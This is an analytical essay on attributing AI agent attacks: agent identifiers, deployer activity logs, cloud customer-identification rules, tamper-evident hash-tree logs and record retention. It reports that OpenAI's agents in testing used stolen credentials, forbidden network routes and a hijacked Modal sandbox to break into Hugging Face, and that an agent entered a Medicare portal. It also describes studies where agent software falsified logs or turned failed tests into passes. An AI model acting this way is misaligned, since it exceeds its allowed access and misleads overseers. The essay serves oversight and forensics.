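*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes that agents identify themselves. An agent's request to a website could include a line naming the agent, as a browser's requests already name the browser. The identifier could show only that an agent was involved, or it could point to a particular agent and, through it, to the user, the developer and the deployer. The deployer is the company that runs the AI system and serves it to users, and is often also the developer.

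The identifier could lead to an "agent card" with details such as who is using the agent, what it may do, which tools it has and what its goals are. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could take the identifier from the transactions, find the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session, because an investigator may otherwise not know whom to ask.

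A plain line of text is easy to copy, so anyone could send requests under another company's identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls for cryptography to prevent this forgery. The deployer can sign the identifier with a secret key, and a website can check the signature with the matching public key. But an intruder who steals the secret key can sign as the deployer. The paper leaves open when an identifier should reveal the user, and how to stop attackers from using identifiers to find agents to attack.

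An identifier shows whose agent it is but not what the agent is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a website should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. The user would create a digital authorisation for the agent, much as people already let a calendar application read their appointments.

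If the freelancer's agent had carried such an authorisation, limited to reading public schedules, the port would have had evidence that the break-in went beyond what she had approved. But an operator could easily fake this evidence by signing a narrow authorisation and privately giving the agent broader instructions, so investigators would still need to see the instructions.

Standards for agent identity are incomplete. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, whose standards let people sign in to one service with an account from another. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) reported that no technical standard covered a delegation from start to finish, and that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. In August, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026),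 in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, still listed agent identity standards among the unfinished work on which other safeguards depend.

Researchers have made more progress on cases where one agent hands work to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to stop an agent from passing on more permission than it received. It also covers a scheme that can revoke one link in a chain of delegations without removing an agent's access if another valid chain supports it. Such a chain could help with attribution if someone kept a copy. At Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had to work out from messages and reasoning text which coordinator had given each assignment. Signed delegations would have recorded this directly, though only for agents that used the scheme.

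### Who would carry one

An agent can leave out its identifier and use a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents without a trusted identifier, or require proof that a person is present for risky actions. They also note that an agent might forge or steal identity documents to pass such a check. The agents at Hugging Face used stolen credentials and forbidden routes to the internet, so they would probably have left out their identifiers too.

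Who can add the identifier also depends on where the agent's tools run. If they run on the deployer's machines, the deployer can add it to every request. If they run on the customer's computer, as they often do with coding agents, requests go straight from there to the website, so the customer's software has to add the identifier, and a spy would remove the code that does this.

Identifiers are therefore most useful for accidents. Chan and colleagues would extend them to agents that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. If that agent had sent an identifier with its requests, the portal's own log could have contained OpenAI's name from 19 June. Services Australia might still have missed the break-in, since an identifier in a log doesn't raise an alarm, but the agency would not have needed OpenAI to tell it whose agent was responsible.

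### Activity logs kept by deployers

Investigators can use an identifier to find out which company to ask, but the company also needs records to search. Chan and colleagues propose activity logs, in which deployers would record much of what a transcript contains, with the level of detail depending on the risk. Usage logs are organised by request, so an investigator who has only a usage log must reconstruct the agent's run from individual requests.

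Websites and other services that agents use could keep logs too. Investigators could then use the deployer's log to see how an agent came to make a request and the service's log to see what the request did. Chan and colleagues add that a user may stop one agent and start another with the same memory and purpose, so investigators may have to join several logs to follow a single operation.

Logs of this kind can reveal a great deal about the user, especially if the agent books their doctor's appointments, pays their bills and answers their letters. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's activities could be easier to monitor than people's own, because they all pass through the deployer. They suggest limiting how much detail investigators can see and how many records they can open. Most requests might need only totals or records without names, and investigators could see identities if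 they stated a compelling reason. The paper cites US commodities regulation, where the regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size.

Requiring identifiers could also strengthen the largest companies. If banks and shops accepted agents only from approved deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if their agents were intrusive or worked badly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues suggest free tools for adding identifiers, which would keep small operators in the market. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. But an identifier that anyone could get automatically and for free might show only that two requests came from the same agent, not who was behind them.

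| | Planted markers | Identifiers and activity logs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents on hosted models that read the marked content, whether or not their operators want to be found | Agents whose deployers or operators take part, including those on open-weight models |
| When the victim learns something | After a developer has searched its log | On contact, if the victim checks |
| Privacy | Developers search many customers' sessions but disclose only the matches | A standing record of what everyone's agents do, including those that cause no harm |
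| Ways to evade it | Reword or delete what the agent reads, or use a model without a log | Leave the identifier out, or steal someone else's |
| Who has to cooperate | The developer, the authority and whoever controls the place where the marker goes | Deployers, users' software, websites, and a body that issues or certifies identifiers |

Wider use of identifiers could help websites decide which visitors to target with markers. If most legitimate agents carried an identifier, a website would have a reason to plant a marker in the next page it served to an automated visitor without one. Some people would leave identifiers off their agents for privacy, so a missing identifier alone should not be enough for a developer to disclose a user's name.

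## Customer identification by cloud operators

An attacker who runs an open-weight model and leaves out the identifier can avoid both kinds of tracing, but still needs hardware that can run the model. The most capable open-weight models need several specialised chips working together, and few people own such machines. Many attackers will therefore have to rent them, and the cloud operator may then be the only company that has dealt with the attacker directly.

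### What an operator can record

Suppose the freelancer in Lisbon had rented a more powerful machine in Frankfurt and run an open-weight model on it, instead of using the Toronto studio's key. The innocent studio would not be involved, but investigators would have no usage log containing the request for the schedules by Friday. The Frankfurt operator could still keep several useful records without reading anything on the machine.

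| Record | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment | Who opened the account and who paid | Whether the name is genuine; whether someone else was using the account |
| Times and internet addresses of logins | Where the customer connected from, and whether anyone was connected during the attack | The real location, if the customer used a relay; instructions left earlier |
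| Hardware and hours | Whether the machine could run a large model, and whether it was on at the time | Which model it ran, if any |
| Destination, time and volume of traffic | That the machine contacted the port and received about as much data as the port lost | The content of encrypted traffic; whether another machine was sending the commands |

The login times help investigators judge whether a person was steering the attack. If the freelancer logged in at six, left after ten minutes and did not return before the break-in, she was probably not typing commands while it happened, though she might have ordered it before she left. The traffic record comes from a company that usually has no stake in whether the agent acted alone, so investigators can use it to check statements from those who do.

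The instructions might remain in a transcript on the machine's disk, but customers who pay by the hour usually delete a machine when they finish with it.

### What researchers expected operators to detect

Research arguments for identifying cloud customers were mostly about finding out who was building dangerous models, rather than who had used one in an attack. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require operators to check their customers, keep records and report high-risk ones. The scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover only developers of the most advanced models. They argued that this would allow more precise controls than the alternatives, but acknowledged that it would not address every risk from AI.

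Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud operators already have most of the information needed to estimate how much computing a job uses and whether it is training a model or running one, without seeing the customer's data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends a lot of data between them. An agent working for one person uses far fewer chips and leaves them idle while it waits for websites to reply.

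A system built to detect large training runs would miss most attackers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set an initial reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A machine with eight chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do about 2 × 10²² operations in a month, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. Such a machine can run many capable open-weight models. For its records to help in a case like the port's, the operator would have to keep them on small customers too.

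### The American proposal of January 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered foreign customers of any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) relies on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directs Commerce to propose rules for identifying foreign customers. Joe Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, added reports on training runs and checks by foreign resellers. Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President powers over foreign dealings in a national emergency.

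The Commerce Department wanted to make it easier to trace attacks to foreign hackers who use American servers. These hackers rent servers, use them briefly and move to others, often before investigators can obtain any records. They may also rent through foreign resellers that do not track who their customers are, in which case a court order to the American operator produces only the reseller's name.

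The proposal would require each American operator to have a written programme for identifying customers. The operator would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and log the IP address and time of each connection used to manage the account. If the customer was a company, the operator would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. It could check identities with documents or by other means, but would need to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

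Operators would have to make their foreign resellers run similar programmes, and drop any reseller within 30 days if they knew it had not fixed its failings. Commerce's definition of cloud services also included free trials and proxy services, which relay internet traffic. An attacker using an American proxy might therefore have had to identify himself to two companies.

Under the proposed rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI policies as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a cloud operator would have 15 days to tell Commerce that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with hacking. It would have to report the customer's identity, security practices and certain security breaches over the previous four years, along with the training run's estimated number of computing operations, planned dates and type of chip. Breaking the rules could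 cost an operator $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

A cloud operator could ask for an exemption from identifying customers if it had a good programme for detecting abuse. The US Department of Commerce would consider whether the operator voluntarily gave the police forensic information. An exemption might lead to better evidence in some cases, since an operator that watches for attacks can save a disk before the attacker deletes it. But the police might then have a detailed record of what a machine did and only an email address for its user.

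### Objections and present status

The Commerce Department had asked for comments on the idea in 2021 and received 21. Some argued that skilled attackers would get past any identity check. Anthropic's experience with stolen keys, front companies and resellers suggests they were largely right, though checks would catch careless attackers who use their own documents or payment cards.

Most commenters who discussed the burden expected compliance to be expensive. Operators did not collect a standard set of customer data, though most already asked for an email address and a payment method. Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to operators outside the United States, especially because Commerce could restrict accounts from a whole country if many hackers there used American services. If the customers most eager to avoid attention left first, American investigators would lose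 some of the records they can obtain now.

Some commenters worried about conflict with the European Union's data protection law and California's privacy act. Others wanted American police to have easier access to the details of people who register internet domains, which had become harder to get since the European law took effect. Commerce replied that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but European regulators and courts would ultimately decide how the European law applied.

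The proposal would also affect Americans, because an operator can't tell which customers are foreign without asking. It would collect basic details from everyone and verify only the foreign customers, which would give a foreign attacker a reason to pose as an American. The operator would have to take reasonable care to establish the identity of anyone who claimed to be American, but a stolen American identity might be enough to avoid the full check.

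Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's copy, collected in March 2025, lists it as proposed. A 2026 summary of the department's plans for trade-related rules, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the proposal as due within a year, planned for later, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only a selection of rules, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has abandoned the proposal. The most similar entry is a long-term plan for a rule on risky transactions involving data centres.

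Part of the legal basis is also gone. Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. The training-run reports and the reseller duties relied on that order. Trump's 2021 order would still be the natural basis for a narrower customer identification rule.

### Remote access to chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports to most of the world. That May, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, once the rescission is official there would apparently be no American export control on renting out computers through the cloud.

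The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule has taken longer than expected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in May 2026 that Commerce's announcement of the rescission was itself a rule. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that the AI Diffusion Rule therefore remains legally in effect. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, noted in its mid-2026 review that Commerce had still not formally rescinded it.

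In guidance issued in May 2025, summarised in WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), Commerce told chip exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud operator buying their chips cannot confirm that its own customers are based outside China. The operator could satisfy an exporter by stating where its customers are based, without keeping a record of who used which machine at a given time.

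The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips much as it controls their export. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another in January 2026, which went to the Senate. If such a bill became law, cloud operators would probably have to identify customers to comply, and investigators might be able to use the records. But an attacker could avoid these checks by renting older or less powerful chips, which can still run smaller open-weight models.

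### Modal and the open endpoint

The Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of what customer identification can achieve, because OpenAI's agents worked from a machine that the cloud operator Modal had rented to somebody else. Modal said in a statement that the customer had published an application designed to compile and run code from anyone on the internet. The application had no login. Modal lets customers open their applications to the public in this way, but never by default.

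The agents did not break into Modal itself. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer's endpoint "allowed anyone on the internet to use their sandboxes". Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later revised its timeline to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised.

The agents took full control of the customer's part of the machine. OpenAI found that they used it to try stolen credentials on other services, relay requests and run code inside Hugging Face. They also added it to Hugging Face's private network. A victim who traced this traffic would have reached Modal, which could have looked up the account.

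Modal has not named the customer or described the identity checks it had made. Dubach reports that Hugging Face described whoever deployed the application as an unknown third party. If Modal had verified the customer's passport, investigators would have had the real name of the person who left the application open to outsiders. They could have questioned that person, but this would not have led them to OpenAI unless the person had kept access logs.

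The 2024 proposal would not have filled the gap. It defines a customer as whoever contracts with the operator for an account, and the agents had no contract with anyone. The duty to check identities applies to people who open accounts, and visitors to this application did not need one. They would have gone unchecked even if Modal's customer counted as a cloud operator itself, which a lawyer might argue because it offered free computing to the public. The proposal would have required Modal to log the connections used to manage the account, but not those of visitors to the application.

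The visitors' addresses would have been the more useful record. The agents reached the internet through OpenAI's Artifactory server, so their requests probably came from an address that investigators could have traced to OpenAI. Investigators would not have needed an identity check on OpenAI, and the proposal would not have required one because OpenAI is an American company. In the end, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs that the agents had left on the rented machine, according to the account that Schneier quotes.

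### Where identification stops

An attacker can choose an operator in a country that does not require identity checks, which is one reason Egan and Heim wanted the United States to seek international agreement. The 2024 proposal also excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American operators, and large operators commonly serve European customers through them. If the freelancer's server in Frankfurt had belonged to such a subsidiary, the operator might not have had to identify her unless Commerce treated the subsidiary as a reseller.

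Each layer of resale adds another company that would have to check its customers, and even honest small resellers may find this hard. Commerce proposed letting American resellers adopt the identification programme of the operator they buy from, so they would not have to design their own, but they would still have to check their customers.

Customer identification does not cover people who use their own computers. A state with its own data centre does not need to rent, and the agents at Modal showed that an intruder can use a machine somebody else is paying for. The rules would therefore tend to catch criminals and small groups more often than intelligence services. An operator's records could still help clear a wrongly accused state if they connected an attack to an ordinary customer with no link to that state's government.

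Honest customers have reason to object if operators record more than names and bills. A competitor can use the size and dates of a training run to estimate when to expect a new model, and some operators, such as Google, develop models themselves. An operator that inspected the programs on its machines could also see customers' code, data and model files. The proposal would allow only employees who needed identity records to see them, but the training-run reports would go to Commerce, which would then hold commercially valuable information about many foreign companies.

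Some customers already use chips that can keep data encrypted even while a program is using it, so the operator cannot read the machine's memory. This protection is useful to hospitals and banks, but also to attackers. The operator could still record the customer's name, hours of use, hardware and network traffic. But investigators who copied the running machine probably could not read the agent's instructions without the customer's keys.

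## Logs that reveal tampering and logs that protect privacy

Whoever holds a record can usually edit it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR and Redwood Research were unredacted, but the researchers could only look for signs of redaction. Cryptography lets a company prove that it has not altered a record since a certain date, without revealing the rest of its customers' data. The proof depends on something the company gave an outsider on that date, so the company has to prepare before an incident.

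### Hashes, chains and trees

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. With a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains, a company that gives someone the hash of a file therefore can't later pass off a different file as the original. Hash methods can become insecure over time, and researchers broke an older one, SHA-1, in 2017.

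Suppose the developer in the port's case logged eight requests from the freelancer's agent, and the first contains her instruction to get the schedules by Friday. To build a *hash chain*, the developer hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and so on, so that the eighth hash depends on all eight entries. If someone later rewords the instruction, every hash in the chain changes. But to show that the instruction is in the chain, the developer has to supply data for each of the seven later links, which becomes unwieldy when a log has millions of entries.

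A *hash tree*, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, makes the proof much shorter. The developer hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Groups of four | h1234, h5678 |
| Top value | The hash of h1234 and h5678 together |

To prove that the instruction is in the log, the developer supplies the entry and three hashes, h2, h34 and h5678. The investigator hashes the entry to get h1, combines that with h2 to get h12, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the top value the developer gave out earlier, the entry was already in the log at that time. The investigator can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

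Each time the log doubles in size, the proof that it contains a particular entry grows by one hash. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, thirty hashes are enough for a log of a billion entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte.

Someone could still guess a short entry, such as "yes", by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results. The developer can prevent this by adding random characters to each entry before hashing it.

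### Why an outsider must hold the top value

If only the developer has the top value, it can reword the instruction, recalculate every hash and present a tree with no visible fault. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that a log's owner could rewrite the whole chain and that only a value stored elsewhere would expose this. The developer therefore has to store the top value, which reveals nothing about customers, outside its control, for example with an auditor, with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly).

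As the log grows, the developer deposits new values and can prove that each version of the log extends the previous one. For example, the port's log had four entries at noon, with the value h1234, and eight by evening. The developer supplies h5678, and anyone can combine it with h1234 and check that the result matches the evening value.

A dishonest developer could keep two versions of its log and give the top value of one to its auditor and the top value of the other to the police. Each version would pass every check on its own, so the auditor and the police have to compare the values they received. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested ten such forked logs in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their system detected all ten when top values were given to outsiders and none when they weren't.

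A developer can also change any entry not yet covered by a lodged value. Bindschaedler and colleagues lodged a value after every 100 entries, so if the agent acts once a second, up to 100 seconds of entries could be changed. They estimated the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, against $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Each lodging costs the same however many entries it covers, so a developer using the cheaper network could lodge a value every minute for about $3.30 a day.

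Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain doesn't require the disputing parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They did not test the other options, and they accept that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper for parties that already share an auditor. Their argument has some force for rival governments, because Washington and Beijing might never agree on an auditor but could both read a public blockchain. If a Chinese developer had recorded its values there before an attack, American investigators could at least rule out edits to the transcript after the accusation.

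### Intruders and dishonest owners

Early work on such logs was meant to protect an honest owner from an intruder. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method, which needs little computation, to stop someone who captures a machine from reading its earlier log entries or altering them undetected. The machine uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code for each entry, then derives the next key with a function that can't be reversed and discards the old one, so an intruder who finds the current key can't recover the earlier ones. A separate, trusted machine can check the codes. In Schneier and Kelsey's patent, a partly trusted verifier can also read and check entries but can't change them without detection.

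This design would suit a company whose own agents might break into its systems, as OpenAI's did, and try to alter its logs. It is much less useful when the company is the suspect, because such logs work only if the logging machine "is honest when the logs are written", as Kelsey put it in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006).

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead assumes that the log's owner might be dishonest. In its design, the sender of each event receives a new top value and immediately passes it to outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors can then demand proof that an event is still in the log, or that events have only been added. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that one event was in the log, where a chain might need 800 megabytes.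 It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

Crosby and Wallach point out that auditors have to check the log, because an owner who knows that nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught. They also designed a way for a company to delete old entries and prove that it removed only those it was allowed to, which would help a developer once its logs' retention period had ended.

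### Certificate Transparency

The best-established use of these methods is on the web. When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends it a file called a certificate. In that file, a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can more easily impersonate the site.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs, built as hash trees, that record website certificates. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse any certificate that arrives without one. Apple's and Chrome's rules often require timestamps from two or more logs, according to a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body. Anyone can search the logs, so website owners can check for certificates they never requested.

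In *Incident Report*, published on 3 September 2025, the researcher Zhang (2025) reported improper-looking certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that the internet company Cloudflare runs to translate website names into network addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) confirmed the next day that a certificate authority called Fina had issued twelve without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Three were still valid on the day of Zhang's report. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

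CyberInsider notes that Fina belonged to Microsoft's root programme, the list of authorities that Microsoft's software trusts. Cloudflare learned of the certificates from other people, some of whom wrote to the Certificate Transparency mailing list. The first certificate had existed for about nineteen months by then. So a bad entry in a public log may go unnoticed for a long time, even when it concerns an address that a large security company owns.

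Outsiders also have to trust each log to some extent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people. But the operator would have to keep doing so indefinitely, because a browser that remembers an old top value will require proof that every later version of the log extends it. If two victims compared the versions they were shown, the log's signatures would prove the deception.

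An AI developer couldn't publish its usage log in this way without exposing its customers. It could publish only the top values, but then nobody outside would know which entries ought to be there. Website owners, by contrast, know which certificates they asked for and have a reason to look for others. If a developer dropped an attack from its log, the person most likely to notice would be the attacker, who wouldn't report it. Developers could return a signed receipt for every request, as certificate logs do. Police who seized an attacker's computer could then use the receipts to check whether the developer still had the matching entries.

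### Logs for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply these methods to agents. *Right to History* (2026) adapts the design of Certificate Transparency to record an agent's actions at the operating-system level. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole run with a signature and an outside timestamp. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an IETF draft standard for agent identity requires audit records to be tamper-evident. This requirement binds only those who choose to implement the draft.

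Measured overhead is low. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded an event in about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports about 44,600 chained events a second on one core, or about 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times as long as its unprotected baseline takes, but the baseline only adds an item to a list in memory. A single step by an agent typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so neither system would noticeably slow it. Both sets of figures come from people testing their own software, mostly on artificial workloads.

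Price is therefore not the main obstacle, yet few agents have such logs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

They also tested what a hash chain can detect by adding one to a coding agent called aider and making the agent's software write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the chain's check because none had changed since the software first wrote it.

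A log that the agent's software could not alter did much better. The researchers placed a separate program between the agent and its model to record every request and reply, and had the test environment record which programs ran and which files changed. Comparing this log with the agent's own record exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The extra log needed about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, or 2.78 times in the form the researchers stored it.

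They then retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 requests in that test, and every copy matched the separate log exactly. An AI developer's usage log can therefore provide an independent check on a transcript that a customer gives to the police.

Even a developer's log can contain false information that the agent's software gave the model. In 14 runs, the researchers had the software change any failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model. Tests failed in 11 of those runs, and the log of requests and replies then contained the false result. In all 11, the separate record of how each program had ended exposed the change.

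### What each privacy method reveals

An investigator rarely needs a developer's whole log. Several methods can limit what the investigator sees, and each has its own way of misleading.

| Method | What the investigator learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing single encrypted entries | The full text of those entries, and some details of the others, such as times | The company may choose unrepresentative entries |
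| Private matching | Which items appear on both parties' lists, and usually how long the lists are | Either party can leave items out or add guesses |
| Secure hardware | The answer from an agreed program, with evidence that this program ran | The company may feed it an incomplete log |
| Automated summaries | General patterns across many users | The summary may be wrong, or omit rare cases |

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. A company could give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, along with proof that they belong to the log, and the auditor couldn't read the rest. But the company derives these keys from a master key for each batch, so a court that obtained a master key could read every entry in that batch. A company can also erase old entries and keep their hashes. *aiAuthZ* does this, and its chain can still be verified afterwards.

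The auditor can guard against a selective release by choosing entries at random. If the company filed the number of entries along with the top value, it can't later claim the log was shorter. If it can't or won't produce 5% of the entries, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. With a check like this, METR and Redwood Research could have found out whether OpenAI was withholding any transcripts, though they would still have needed to find the ones that mattered.

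*Private matching* lets two parties compare lists without exchanging them. Swapping hashes would not be enough for something like internet addresses. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type, so a computer could hash them all and look up the answers. In one common method, each side scrambles the hashes on its own list with a secret number, sends them over, and then scrambles the other side's list too. If the secret numbers are *a* and *b*, an item *x* ends up as:

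(H(*x*)^*a*)^*b* = (H(*x*)^*b*)^*a*

Here H(*x*) is the item's hash, converted to a suitable number, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so an item on both lists ends up with the same value. The values for items on only one list look like random numbers to anyone without both secrets.

With private matching, Hugging Face could have asked every major developer in July whether it recognised any of the indicators that Hugging Face had not made public. OpenAI could have listed its server names, which would have produced a match as soon as Hugging Face found one of them in its logs. The method works less well when either side is unwilling or dishonest. A state agency that had ordered an attack would leave its servers off the list, and a dishonest questioner could fill its own list with guesses to find out what the other side knew.

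The chips that keep a cloud customer's data encrypted while a program is using it can also sign a statement identifying the program. A developer could load its log into a machine with such chips and let the police search it for a planted marker. The police would see only the matching session, and the developer would not learn which marker they were looking for, so it could not warn the customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using this hardware during recording to prove that an agent's actions passed through unmodified logging software, but they have not built such a system. Crosby and Wallach caution that such systems depend on protecting the hardware from someone with complete physical access, which a developer has if it owns the machine.

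Automated summaries reveal the least about individuals. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, uses Claude to describe conversations, group similar ones and write a general description of each group without personal details. It drops groups below a minimum size. Analysts can then study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A system like this could help a developer notice thousands of accounts doing the same thing, like those in the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. It would be a poor way to find one careful attacker, whose conversations might well form a group small enough to be dropped.

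A model's summary can also introduce errors. Dai and colleagues had three AI models identify which evidence in agents' records rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, and the most discriminating model detected only about half of the altered records.

### Intact records that are false or incomplete

A tamper-evident log can show that a company has not changed an entry since lodging the log's top hash with an outside party, but the entry may have been false from the start. The proof is still useful because it limits when the company could have lied. If a false entry predates the victim's complaint, the company either planned the deception early or had a more innocent reason for the error. The evidence is strongest for entries the company wrote before it had any reason to think they would matter.

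An intact log can also be missing entries without anyone intending to deceive. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, rejects any model reply that requests several actions at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one test, this fault and a similar one affected 19 of the agent's 28 runs, though each record looked complete.

Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments, and all the hashes are correct, but the mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call the matter undecided until another record identified the sender.

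Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that a log written only by the party under audit can never establish a claim about everything that party did. If the party leaves an act out, the log is identical to one from a history in which the act never happened, so examining the log cannot show whether it did. Disproving such a claim can be easier, since one authentic record of a violation is enough.

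The same imbalance applies to whether anyone ordered an attack. One authentic entry containing the order would settle the question, but someone could still have given the order even if a billion intact entries don't contain it.

Putting a log's top value on a blockchain also doesn't force a company to hand anything over. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the parties need a separate agreement about storing and disclosing the entries. If the only copy of the log disappears, the value still proves that the log existed, but nobody can recover its contents. In another of Zhao's examples, a firm loses an hour of its approval records while moving them to new storage, so nobody can tell whether the agent had permission for an email it sent. Zhao would report the loss as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof that the email broke the rules.

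## How long to keep records: telephone data, domain registrations and ChatGPT logs

Developers routinely delete logs when the retention period (how long a company keeps a record) ends, and a hash stored with an outside party can't restore them. Longer retention periods help investigators when an attack is discovered late, but they also leave companies holding private information about millions of people who had no part in any attack. Europeans have argued about this tradeoff in telephone records for twenty years. Similar disputes have arisen over records of who registered internet domains and, since 2025, over deleted ChatGPT conversations.

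### Telephone and internet records in Europe

The European Union adopted its Data Retention Directive in 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London. It made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years, so that police could use them to investigate serious crime. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from roughly where, but not what anybody said. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The Court objected to general and indiscriminate retention as a disproportionate interference with privacy and data protection, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

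The Court did not forbid retention altogether. Its later rulings allow governments to demand more data for more serious purposes (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*).

| Purpose | What a government may make companies keep |
|---|---|
| National security | Traffic and location data on everyone, with safeguards |
| Serious crime | Traffic and location data that the law targets by person, place, period or another objective criterion |
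| Ordinary crime | Everyone's internet addresses, if companies keep them so separate from other data that nobody can use them to build a picture of a person's private life |

The rule for ordinary crime comes from *La Quadrature du Net II*, a 2024 ruling about how France identifies people who share copyrighted files. The rule matters most for cyberattacks, where an internet address may be the only lead to a person. Lawyers disagree about whether the Court changed its position on addresses or just decided an unusual case. Some doubt that the separation will hold, since the authorities may have other data to combine with the addresses.

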